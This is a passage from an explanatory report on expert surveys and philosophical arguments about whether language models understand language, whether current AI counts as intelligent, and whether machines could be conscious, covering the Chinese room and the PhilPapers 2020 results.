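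Their first theorem shows that the learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value in every context where it is valid, as "2+2" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, querying whether "2+2" equals each one, and stops at the first match. It then represents "2+2" by the position of that match in the list. "4" and "2+2" lead to the same position, so D only has to check whether two positions are equal. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list.

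The second theorem shows that the learner can fail when values vary with context. Merrill and colleagues built a family of tiny programming languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be any whole number or infinity. Each program checks whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner tests values of n up to 1,000 and the check is true every time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. The check on n = 1,001 would be true in the first case and false in the second, and the results so far can't distinguish the two. The same problem arises at a larger number however many values the learner tests.

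The learner's failure depends on the strict assumptions that assertions are its only source of information, that n has no upper limit, and that a single mistake in any context counts as failure. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say they have not proved anything about natural languages, though they think a similar result probably holds there.

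Neither theorem settles the 2022 question. A learner who sometimes gets a hidden number wrong may still understand a language in some non-trivial sense, just as people who make mistakes do. And someone who thinks understanding requires connecting words to things wouldn't count successful emulation as understanding, because the learner finds out only which expressions match. You can know that "this cat" and "the cat that Mary owns" refer to the same animal without being able to point to it.

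### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer propose that researchers may be dealing with several kinds of understanding. They describe the human kind as needing little data and compressing what it learns into simple models of cause and effect, as in the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's short account of planetary motion in terms of gravity. Language models rely on enormous numbers of statistical correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it makes sense to dismiss these correlations as shortcuts if they let a system do what people do with concepts, or things that people can't do. They suggest that AI may have produced new members of "a larger zoo of related concepts".

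Others had made similar proposals. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, accuse critics of language models of treating understanding as one uniform thing that models either have or lack. More recently, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, tied three levels of understanding to what researchers find inside networks:

- Conceptual understanding means that a model has linked the many appearances of one thing or property.
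- State-of-the-world understanding means that it has learned how things happen to be connected and keeps up with changes.
- Principled understanding means that it has replaced a collection of memorised facts with a compact procedure that connects them.

This helps describe uneven abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports experiments in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. If a system had fully learned the rule, its accuracy shouldn't depend so much on what the message says. Newer reasoning models do much better, although the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

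If there are several kinds of understanding, the 2022 statement becomes easier to accept, because any non-trivial kind is enough. But the proposal may make agreement too easy. A sceptic can grant that models have some interesting ability and still deny that it counts as understanding. Bender and Koller, for example, accept that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning" but object to saying that it understands.

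### Is the split a verbal dispute?

A verbal dispute disappears once the parties say what they mean by a word. The classic example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

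In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The parties stop using the disputed word and its close synonyms. They then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would at least partly settle the original dispute. The dispute was about more than a word if they find such a sentence, and probably verbal if they can't.

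Suppose one respondent, Ana, agreed with the text-only statement and another, Ben, disagreed. If they aren't allowed to say "understand", "comprehend" or "know what it means", they have to discuss more specific claims.

| Some text-only model could… | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| answer questions about a new story as well as a careful reader | Yes | Yes |
| keep a consistent internal record of the events in the story | Yes | Yes |
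| pick out a coconut the first time someone connects it to a camera | No | No |
| have the experience of following the story | No | No |

If this is all that matters to them, their dispute is verbal. Ana uses "understand" for the abilities in the first two rows, and Ben also requires one of the others. Chalmers recommends giving such senses separate labels, such as "understand₁" and "understand₂", and checking whether the parties disagree about either.

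Now suppose Ben answers "no" in the first row because he thinks a model without experience of the world will eventually misread a story about it. Then he and Ana disagree about what a machine can do, and an experiment could help decide who is right.

A disagreement about the last row can be especially hard to restate in other words. If Ana thought that a text-only model could have experiences and Ben didn't, they might agree about everything the model does but still need words like "experience" or "conscious" to state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks that such a dispute can still be real. In his terms, the parties have reached bedrock, a concept so basic that there are no simpler words for it.

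Ana and Ben might also have a sensible argument about how people *ought* to use the word. Chalmers gives the example of astronomers debating whether to count Pluto as a planet. Their dispute was verbal, but the choice of word still had consequences. The choice of "understand" has consequences too. Bender and Koller object to it partly because they think it misleads the public about what the systems can do.

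The published results suggest that the split was only partly about the meaning of "understand". Answers to the text-only statement correlated moderately with answers to statements about scaling and linguistic structure, neither of which contains that word. The correlations don't show that anyone answered one question because of their view on another. Different uses of the word can also hide disagreement, since two people among the 51% might have ticked the same box while one meant competent use and the other meant something much closer to human thought.

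To run the test properly, a survey would have to ask the same people several things:

- whether they agree with the original statement
- whether they agree with a set of specific claims like those in the table, none of which uses "understand" or a synonym, with the same allowance for data and computing power
- for each claim, whether changing their mind about it would change their answer to the original statement
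- which abilities they think a system should need before researchers say that it understands

The analysis would then compare individuals from the two sides, because group averages could match even if few individual answers did. Two people would be having a verbal dispute if they disagreed about the original statement and the proper use of the word but agreed on all the specific claims, and a substantive dispute if they disagreed about a claim that both considered decisive. This comparison can't be made with the 2022 answers, because all three statements about language understanding contain the word itself.

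## Whether researchers call current models intelligent

Højer and colleagues asked researchers which abilities a system needs to be called intelligent and which abilities they think current language models have. The answers help show whether researchers disagree about the word or about the models, though the questions were about "intelligence" rather than "understanding". Most respondents chose the same few criteria but were almost evenly split on whether current models meet them. They were less divided on whether to call current systems intelligent, with about 29% saying yes and 71% saying no.

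### How the team ran the survey

The team posted its questionnaire on Bluesky and LinkedIn, on seven mailing lists and on the internal lists of research groups its members knew. The lists covered machine learning, language data, cognitive science and neuroscience, among other fields. As with the 2022 survey, the response rate is unknown. In *Survey*, an invitation to a neuroscience list, Heinrich (2024) used the subject line to ask what "intelligence" means and whether it applies to ChatGPT. That wording may have attracted people who dislike the word "intelligence" as well as people with a special interest in it.

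The questionnaire was finished by 303 people, and another 86 completed part of it. The largest groups worked in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. Academics outnumbered people from industry by 240 to 59. Most respondents worked in north-western Europe or North America.

Respondents first ticked which of 13 criteria were relevant to their own use of "intelligence". They then rated their agreement that current systems based on large language models are intelligent, on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". After that, they ticked which of the same criteria current systems "such as ChatGPT" lack. The table gives the results for both lists, with the definitions slightly shortened.

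| Criterion | Definition given to respondents | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | logical inference | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | learning, understanding or gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
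| Problem solving | solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | anticipating events and organising actions | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | extracting useful information from the environment and acting on it | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | none | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | none | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | accomplishing defined objectives | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with environment | being embedded in a physical or virtual environment | 45% | 43% |
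| Consciousness | none | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

Respondents had no option to mark a question as ill-posed, which the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers had offered. One respondent, who objected to the notion of intelligence because of its origins in eugenics and racism, reported ticking some criteria "under duress".

### Shared criteria, divided verdicts

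The agreement on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning is real but a little weaker than it appears. Respondents could select as many criteria as they liked and didn't have to say which were essential. The definitions of generalisation and adaptability also overlap, and people who selected one tended to select the other, with a correlation of 0.45, the highest for any pair.

Between 54% and 59% of respondents said current systems lack each of these three abilities, so opinion on whether models can reason or generalise was split nearly as evenly as opinion on the text-only statement in 2022. The dispute over intelligence therefore seems to be less about the meaning of words than the dispute over understanding, because people who look for the same abilities disagree about whether the models have them. Some of that disagreement may still be about words, since Højer and colleagues concede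 that "reasoning" has no settled definition either and deserves its own survey.

More respondents denied that current systems are intelligent (71%) than said the systems lack any particular ability. These figures are compatible, because someone who thinks intelligence requires several abilities can deny that a system is intelligent if it lacks just one. Sceptics also held their view more strongly. Only 3% of respondents strongly agreed that current systems are intelligent and 27% agreed, while 40% disagreed and 31% strongly disagreed. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) Students were more willing than senior researchers to call the systems intelligent, as were people who aim to build intelligent technology.

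About 40% expected future systems to be intelligent, but the question's wording makes this figure hard to interpret. Højer and colleagues asked whether, if current systems don't meet a respondent's criteria, later systems "based on similar technology" will meet them. The question doesn't apply to the roughly 87 people who already considered current systems intelligent, but most of them must have answered it, because only 12 of the 303 respondents skipped it. Some of them may have agreed because they expected future systems to be at least as good, and others may have disagreed because they rejected the premise.

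At least 11% of respondents (40% − 29%) rejected intelligence in current systems but expected it in their successors. Strong disagreement fell from 31% for current systems to 16% for their successors, which could reflect some optimism or reluctance to make a firm prediction.

Doubts about "similar technology" don't rule out intelligent machines built in some other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. That is a higher standard than being intelligent, so the two results are consistent, but neither confirms the other.

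### Ants, chatbots and amoebas

Højer and colleagues also asked respondents which of nine entities they would consider intelligent. Nearly everyone ticked average human adults. Cats and ants each got more ticks than any machine, and amoebas got fewer than current chatbots. Autonomous agents built on language models got slightly fewer ticks than the chatbots, although an agent is usually a chatbot's underlying model with added ways to act.

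More respondents called ants intelligent than called ChatGPT intelligent. This doesn't show that researchers think ChatGPT is less intelligent than an ant, because respondents answered yes or no for each entity and never compared them. Someone who said yes to both might well think the chatbot is far more intelligent. The result does suggest that many respondents had something other than conversation or exam results in mind. An ant finds its way around, perceives its surroundings and deals with obstacles, and these abilities are among the listed criteria.

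Højer and colleagues asked respondents which existing tests measure intelligence, and 62% said that none do. The most popular type of test, chosen by 37%, was tests of generalisation, in which the problems differ from those a system was trained on. Of the respondents, 45% thought that more of their colleagues would share their notion of intelligence than reject it, 20% thought they were in the minority, and 35% weren't sure.

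### Does the 36% show a change since 2022?

Only 36% of respondents ticked "language understanding" as something current systems lack. Højer and colleagues find this surprising because many respondents came from fields where researchers have often argued that models rely on surface patterns. They conclude that the number "indicates a change since 2022", when language-processing researchers split evenly on the text-only statement. If so, the share who deny that models understand language fell from about half to about a third.

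The main problem with this reading is that people could have left the box empty for reasons other than believing that models understand language. They may have been unsure, hurried through the list, or not regarded language understanding as a criterion of intelligence.

ChatGPT has no body, but 47% of respondents didn't tick embodiment as lacking, so some people probably left boxes empty for things they knew it lacked. If people who thought language understanding was missing left its box empty just as often, the 36% who ticked it would represent about 68% who thought it was missing (0.36 ÷ 0.53). That estimate is probably much too high, since only 23% considered embodiment relevant to intelligence, compared with 57% for language understanding, and people presumably take more care over criteria that matter to them. Still, the true share could be well above 36%.

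The comparison with 2022 has other weaknesses, though one difference between the surveys actually favours the team's reading:

- The 2022 statement was about what some model *could* do, while the later question was about what current systems lack. It is easier to accept that a model could understand language than that existing ones do, so the change of tense should have produced more sceptics, not fewer.
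- The 2022 statement was about text-only models, but by late 2024 leading chatbots had also learned from images. The multimodal statement is therefore a closer match, and only 33% rejected it in 2022. Compared with that figure, 36% is no decline at all.
- The respondents in 2022 were published language-processing researchers. The later group included neuroscientists, psychologists and students, and the team didn't check for publications.
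- The 2022 percentages leave out people who opted out. In the later survey, anyone without an opinion would probably have left the box empty and so ended up among the 64%.

Højer and colleagues also kept language understanding, creativity and consciousness out of their main analysis because they had not defined these terms for respondents. For the same reason, answers about any of these terms are a poor basis for claims that opinion is changing.

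The 36% is easier to interpret alongside other figures from the same survey, which share its respondents, date and format. Creativity is the best comparison because respondents also used their own definition of it, and almost the same share considered it relevant to intelligence (56%, against 57% for language understanding). But 50% ticked creativity as lacking, and even larger shares ticked reasoning and planning. So in late 2024, a failure to understand language was not among researchers' most common complaints about chatbots. Opinion may well have softened since 2022, but these two surveys are not enough to show that it did.

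### Understanding without intelligence, and the reverse

The same totals show that many respondents distinguished intelligence from language understanding. Since 71% denied that current systems are intelligent and 36% said that they lack language understanding, at least 35% of respondents, or about half of the sceptics, did the first without doing the second. Some of them may have left the box empty for other reasons, but those who did think that models understand language weren't contradicting themselves.

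To see why, let R be the set of abilities that a person requires for intelligence and H the set of abilities that the person thinks a system has. In the simplest case, the person calls the system intelligent when it has everything required:

intelligent ⇔ R ⊆ H

Suppose a person thinks that intelligence requires generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and that a system can understand language and reason but can't adapt. The person will say that the system understands language but isn't intelligent.

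*А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026) summarises interviews that Sara Talpos conducted for the magazine Undark with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and four other experts. Mitchell imagines that a dishwasher has broken down and ChatGPT recommends pressing the red button to the left of the door. If there are two red buttons, a person will look the machine over and probably work out which one is meant. Mitchell doubts that ChatGPT could apply its own advice in unfamiliar surroundings. Someone could accept that it understood the question and still think this weakness means it is not intelligent.

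A person can also consistently call a chatbot intelligent but deny that it understands language. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist in the same group of interviewees, defines intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to one's surroundings, and thinks current AI systems already do both. One of Anandkumar's examples is a weather-forecasting system, which needs no understanding of language. Someone could apply Anandkumar's definition to a chatbot and still think it doesn't understand language because it has never connected words to things.

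Some definitions rule out one combination or the other. If a person includes language understanding in R, they can't consistently call anything without it intelligent, including ants. The 57% who ticked language understanding as relevant weren't necessarily in this position, because something can count towards intelligence without being essential to it. If a person thinks that real understanding of language requires all the abilities in R, anything that understands language must be intelligent.

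In *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) ask whether it is a coincidence that models gained such wide-ranging abilities from training on language, and whether language may contribute more to human intelligence than many cognitive scientists have assumed. If it does, learning a language might be a good way to become intelligent, even though language and intelligence are separate concepts.

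Other people reject the yes-or-no question. One of Højer and colleagues' respondents credited language models with better language comprehension than any previous system, but wrote that no threshold separates "intelligent" from "unintelligent". The psychologist Alison Gopnik, also interviewed by Talpos, doubts that there is any single ability called intelligence. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the field's name, which people use as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies. Rapaport (2026) argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent. Most of these views would have been hard to express on a scale with no middle and no way to call the question ill-posed.

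### The models of late 2024

"Current systems" in the questionnaire meant the systems of late 2024. The invitation gave Claude and ChatGPT as examples, and the published paper mentions GPT-4 and o1, a model that OpenAI promoted as thinking before it answers. Højer and colleagues didn't ask respondents which chatbots they had used, so respondents may have had older or weaker ones in mind.

The answers about reasoning are probably the most out of date. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a few months after the survey closed. In September 2026, Mukunda's *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* reported that OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Fewer than 59% of the same respondents would probably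 now say that current systems lack logical inference. Their answers on whether these systems are intelligent might have changed less, because people who think intelligence requires adaptability or a body can accept a model's mathematical proof and still not call the model intelligent. Mitchell still argued in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as humans do.

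More recent publications do little to update these figures. O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey of 4,260 AI researchers in March 2026, but they collected the answers in June and July 2024, before Højer and colleagues began, and their published results mainly concern risks and benefits. Asked what worried them most about AI, one respondent named the public's failure to recognise that current AI "is not intelligent". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, a view people can hold whether or not they would call those systems intelligent.

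## What philosophers and consciousness scientists say about machine minds

Højer and colleagues' respondents said more often that current AI systems lack consciousness than that they lack any other trait. Three other surveys asked about machine consciousness more directly. One of them, the 2020 poll of philosophers, also asked about understanding, using a thought experiment in which someone follows a computer program by hand.

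### The 2020 survey of philosophers

Bourget and Chalmers ran their second PhilPapers survey online from 15 October to 16 November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers. About four in five had permanent or tenure-track jobs at philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US. The rest worked in other countries and had published in English. In all, 1,785 people (23%) completed the survey.

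Most questions consisted only of a topic and a list of positions, such as "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could accept a position, lean toward it, lean against it or reject it. They could also write in an alternative or say that the question was too unclear to answer. The published percentages combine those who accept a view with those who lean toward it, so a slight inclination counts as much as firm acceptance.

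In calculating these percentages, Bourget and Chalmers counted people who answered without taking a side, but left out those who skipped a question or didn't know enough about it. If many philosophers are undecided, the percentages for "yes" and "no" are both low. The percentages among only those who took a side are more comparable to the agreement rates in the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers.

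Both questions about machines were among 60 extra questions. Each extra question was compulsory for a random sixth of the respondents, or about 300 people, and roughly 800 more volunteered to answer it. Volunteers could easily be unusual, so Bourget and Chalmers compared the compulsory group with everyone who saw the question. In the compulsory group, 37.9% said that some future AI systems are conscious, compared with 36.8% of everyone. Both figures are a little lower than the headline result because they count people who skipped the question. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were also overrepresented, and correcting for that lowered the 37.9% to 35.2%. The biases that Bourget and Chalmers could measure therefore changed the result by only a few points, but they think others probably remain, since they knew little about the philosophers who didn't respond.

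### Which beings philosophers think are conscious

The question about consciousness reads, "Other minds (for which groups are some members conscious?)". Respondents judged each of ten groups separately. The table shows the answers of 1,092 philosophers, from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, the survey's official results page. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two.

| Group | Accept or lean toward | Reject or lean against | Neither |
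|---|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.1% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Newborn babies | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Future AI systems | 39.2% | 26.8% | 34.0% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% | 27.1% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% | 13.1% |
| Current AI systems | 3.4% | 82.4% | 14.2% |
| Particles | 2.0% | 89.1% | 8.9% |

Only two of the philosophers surveyed rejected the idea that adult humans are conscious. The rest of the 5% who did not accept it were 51 people who gave some other kind of answer to the whole question.

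A larger share of respondents were undecided about future AI systems than about any other group. The 39% of philosophers who leaned toward thinking such systems would be conscious still outnumbered those who leaned against it, by 428 to 293, and made up 59% of those who took a side.

Only 3.4% of respondents, or 37 people, thought that any AI system of 2020 was conscious. Some of them may have thought so because they believe consciousness is widespread. Twenty-two respondents said that some particles are conscious. If all 22 also selected current AI systems, only 15 people attributed consciousness to AI but not to particles.

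The words "some members" make it easier to answer yes, because a single conscious system at any point in the future would be enough. The question has no deadline and doesn't specify a kind of AI, so it covers a detailed simulation of a human brain in the year 3000 as well as a better chatbot. But the question is whether some future systems *are* conscious, not whether they could be. A philosopher who thinks conscious machines are possible but will never be built has no reason to say yes.

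Before the survey opened, Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the percentage for future AI systems. The 59 participants' combined forecast was 52.7%, more than 13 points above the actual result of 39%. They may have overestimated how open philosophers were to the idea, or they may not have allowed for the third of respondents who took no side, without whom the result would have been 59%. On a separate question, Metaculus users give a 57% chance that Chalmers will believe before 2030 that a conscious AI exists. Given the earlier error, it would be unwise to treat that figure as a guide to how philosophers' views will change.

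### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the thought experiment behind the question about understanding. *The Chinese Room Argument*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how Searle imagines being alone in a room while people outside slip Chinese characters under the door. He knows no Chinese, but he follows a program for manipulating the symbols, just as a computer would, and sends strings of characters back out. The replies are so appropriate that the people outside think a Chinese speaker is in the room.

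In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, Searle answers questions in Chinese by following a program, but he understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program would have nothing he lacks, so programming a digital computer may make it appear to understand language but can't produce real understanding. If he is right, a machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell its conversation from a person's, without understanding language.

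A common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle should look for understanding in the whole system, which includes the person in the room, the instructions and the notes. Similarly, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle answered that someone could memorise the program and run it in their head, becoming the whole system without understanding Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can respond that this person would be running a second mind without sharing its knowledge.

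The survey item was "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?" Of the 1,031 philosophers who answered, 67% chose "doesn't understand", 18% chose "understands", and 15% gave some other answer.

It is unclear from the question who or what is supposed to understand. Most readers probably take it to be the room as a whole, but someone thinking of the person inside could answer "doesn't understand" and still accept the systems reply. In PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, where philosophers can make their answers public, one person wrote in "Systems view" instead of choosing either option. Another wrote that the room is "not possible" because of a combinatorial explosion. The idea is that the number of possible conversations grows so fast with their length that no set of written instructions could cover them all.

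### From the room to language models

The Chinese room question is the closest the philosophers' survey came to the dispute about language models, and part of the result applies to those models. The thought experiment assumes that the room's replies are good, so a philosopher who says the room doesn't understand isn't predicting that it will make mistakes. If most respondents judged the room as a whole, then most philosophers think a system can use language competently without understanding it, and better chatbots alone wouldn't change their minds.

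Searle's reasoning would also apply to any other program, including one that has learned its rules from text. Running a language model means doing an enormous number of sums, which a person with enough paper and time could do by hand without knowing the language. Adding pictures wouldn't change this, because they also reach the computer as numbers. Anyone who accepts Searle's general conclusion should have rejected both the text-only and the multimodal statements in the 2022 survey.

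But people can deny that the room understands without accepting that general conclusion, because the survey item doesn't describe the room's program. A respondent might picture a gigantic phrasebook that pairs every message with a stock reply. They can deny that the phrasebook understands anything and still think that a network understands if it keeps track of what a story is about, as the Othello network kept track of the board.

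The answers about consciousness suggest that many philosophers distinguish between the Chinese room and machines in general. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% (39% − 18%) accepted that some future AI systems are conscious without accepting that the room understands. The two groups of respondents weren't identical, but they overlapped heavily, since 925 people completed the entire survey.

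Philosophers may be much more sceptical than language-processing researchers, but comparing the philosophers' 21% with the 51% of researchers who agreed with the text-only statement can't show this. The 2022 statement was about what some text-only model could do, whereas the philosophers judged a single imaginary case, which Searle designed to make the answer "no" seem obvious. Many of them had presumably taught the case for years, so their answers also reflect what they think of his argument.

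The survey's age matters more for the question about current AI than for the one about the Chinese room. The 3.4% figure dates from the autumn of 2020, when GPT-3 was a few months old, so it can't be read as an opinion about the models of 2026. The Chinese room thought experiment hasn't changed since 1980. Neither question was in the first PhilPapers survey in 2009, so there is no earlier result to compare. On questions asked in both surveys, most positions gained or lost less than two points among philosophers who answered both times. If views on the Chinese room are equally stable, a repeat survey would probably give a similar result on that question, even if opinion about current AI had changed.

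### How views about the mind affect the answers

In the survey, 52% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, and 32% favoured non-physicalism. One might expect physicalists to be the ones who believe in conscious machines, since if minds are physical, there seems to be no reason engineers couldn't build one.

Physicalism leaves open which physical things have minds, however. The survey had a separate question about consciousness, and its options divide physicalists into camps that are likely to disagree about machines:

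- Functionalism, with 33% support, is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, such as how it responds to inputs and affects behaviour. Pain would be whatever plays the role of pain, in neurons or in silicon.
- Identity theory, with 13%, is the view that a conscious state simply is a certain kind of brain state. A computer has no brain states, so on the most straightforward version it has no consciousness.
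- Dualism, with 22%, is the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. Most dualists reject physicalism, as one would expect.

Smaller groups favoured panpsychism (8%), the view that consciousness exists throughout nature, and eliminativism (5%), roughly the view that consciousness as people ordinarily conceive of it doesn't exist.

Bourget and Chalmers calculated how strongly the answers to different questions went together. They scored each answer from −2 for "reject" to 2 for "accept". For AI, they gave each respondent one score, based on the most advanced kind of AI system that the respondent considered conscious. They then published the strongest correlations, which include these:

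| Answers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Dualism about consciousness and physicalism about the mind | −0.69 |
| Functionalism about consciousness and physicalism about the mind | 0.45 |
| Consciousness in AI systems and survival of mind uploading | 0.36 |
| The Chinese room understands and dualism about consciousness | −0.35 |

So dualists were less likely than others to say that the room understands, but the link is only moderate. One answer accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation).

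The published list includes no correlations below 0.35 and doesn't pair physicalism with either machine question, so any direct correlation between them must be about 0.35 at most. If physicalism were related to the Chinese room answers only because physicalists aren't dualists, the correlation would be about 0.24 (0.69 × 0.35). That is a real tendency, but it is too weak to predict what a particular physicalist thinks about machines.

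The strongest published link with views on consciousness in AI concerns mind uploading. Asked whether a person survives if a digital emulation replaces their brain, 27% of respondents said yes and 54% said the person dies. The link makes sense because someone who expects to survive as a computer program presumably thinks the program would be conscious. But the emulation could be conscious and still be a different person with the same memories, which may be partly why more philosophers accepted conscious future AI than accepted survival.

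A functionalist can consistently deny that any digital computer will be conscious, for instance by holding that the right functional organisation depends on the hardware as well as the software. An ordinary processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory and works through them in sequence, very unlike a brain. A dualist can consistently think that non-physical consciousness accompanies certain patterns of information processing wherever they occur. In the survey, 39% accepted conscious future AI and only 33% accepted functionalism, so at least some of those who expect conscious machines must have had other reasons.

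Bourget and Chalmers tested whether people who had already seen the Chinese room question, or the one about theories of consciousness, answered differently about other minds, and found no significant difference. Specialists differed somewhat from other respondents, and philosophers of cognitive science were about twice as likely as other philosophers to say that the room understands.

### Researchers at a consciousness conference

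Francken and colleagues surveyed people who study consciousness. They received 307 responses in 2018 and 2019 and discarded nearly half of them, because the respondent hadn't attended either of two conferences, had answered before or didn't study consciousness. Most of the remaining 166 were neuroscientists, psychologists or philosophers, and about 39% were graduate students.

In a survey by Francken and colleagues, 67% of respondents answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes" to a question about machine consciousness. The paper mostly describes the question as whether machines "could have" consciousness, but when reporting the result it says that two-thirds believe "this is or will be the case". The safest reading is the weaker claim that about two-thirds thought machine consciousness was possible.

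On a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 5 ("definitely not"), the average answer was 2.29, slightly more doubtful than "probably yes". Answers varied less than on nearly all other general questions in the survey. However, Francken and colleagues had set the threshold for consensus at more than 75% of respondents on one side, and the answers to the machine question did not reach it.

The conference attendees gave more favorable answers about machine consciousness than the philosophers did (67% against 39%), but the two groups gave very similar answers about animals. Among the attendees, 62% thought that fish are conscious and 26% thought that worms are, compared with 65% and 24% of the philosophers. So the attendees weren't more willing to attribute consciousness in general. They might have had a special sympathy for machines, but the wording is a simpler explanation for at least part of the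 gap. The attendees considered whether machines *could* be conscious, and the philosophers considered whether some future AI systems *are*. The philosophers' figure is also lower because a third of them were undecided. Among those who took a side it was 59%, which is not far from 67%.

The conference answers fit the philosophers' answers in another way. People who thought that science could give a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness were more likely to say yes to machines, but the correlation was only 0.28. It was also the only significant correlation between the machine question and the other general questions. Many respondents combined belief in machine consciousness with doubts about functional explanations. About 67% thought that something would be left over even after scientists had explained all the functions and behaviour that go with consciousness. For two groups in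 the same sample,

share in both ≥ (share in the first) + (share in the second) − 100%

so at least 34% or so must have held both views. They aren't contradictory. Someone can find it mysterious why brains are conscious and still think that a machine could be conscious too.

The theories these researchers favoured may help to explain their openness. Respondents rated ten theories of consciousness, and majorities called three of them promising, all of which can be described without mentioning living tissue. Predictive processing (61%) treats the brain as constantly predicting its own sensory input. Global workspace theory (58%) holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Higher-order theories (54%) hold that a state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state.

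*AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book manuscript, notes that some leading theorists have applied their ideas to machines. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, the best-known advocate of global workspace theory, and two colleagues argued that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few fairly simple changes. One of the colleagues was Hakwan Lau, a prominent defender of higher-order theory. According to the manuscript, integrated information theory, which 45% of respondents to Francken and colleagues' survey found promising, may go further and imply that some existing AI systems are slightly conscious.

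Conference attendees may not represent everyone who studies consciousness. Francken and colleagues also had 66 usable responses from consciousness researchers who hadn't attended, and their average answers to 54 questions closely matched the attendees', with a correlation of at least 0.92. That is reassuring about the survey as a whole, but those 66 were volunteers too, and many probably heard about the survey through the same social media accounts.

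### Forecasts of conscious computers

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 participants to estimate the probability that "digital minds" (computers with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's) are possible, and the probability that someone will create them by certain dates.

| Statement | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
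| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
| … by 2100 | 65% |
| … by 2050 | 50% |
| … by 2040 | 40% |
| … by 2030 | 20% |
| … by 2025 | 4.5% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. The 90% therefore means that half of the participants gave a probability of 90% or more that digital minds are possible, not that 90% of them think so. The 4.5% at the bottom is also a median probability, whereas the similar figure of 3.4% from 2020 is the share of philosophers who thought current AI systems were conscious.

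Another of Caviola and Saad's results can be roughly compared with the philosophers' answers about future AI. 88% of participants thought it at least 50% likely that someone would someday create a digital mind, and most of them would presumably have leaned toward "yes" on the philosophers' question. Among philosophers who took a side, 59% did. AI improved enormously between 2020 and 2025, which may explain some of the difference, but the way Caviola and Saad found their participants probably explains some of it too.

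The survey's organisers recruited through research groups and professional contacts, and also approached people who had published on consciousness and the welfare of AI systems. Someone who considers conscious computers impossible is unlikely to join a research group on digital minds, and may well ignore an invitation to forecast when they will arrive. Suppose 1,000 people know enough to take part, and 400 of them think there is a 60% chance of digital minds by 2050, while the other 600 think there is a 10% chance. The median for the whole group is 10%. If one in ten of the first group takes part but only one in fifty of the second, the survey has 40 people from the first group and 12 from the second. Its median is then 60%, purely because of who took part.

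In the philosophers' survey, specialists' beliefs can differ sharply from their colleagues'. Among those who took a side on God, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers note that prior beliefs may lead people into a specialism, or that the specialism may change their beliefs. Either could be true of people who specialise in digital minds. After years on the subject, they may have found good reasons to take it seriously that their colleagues haven't come across.

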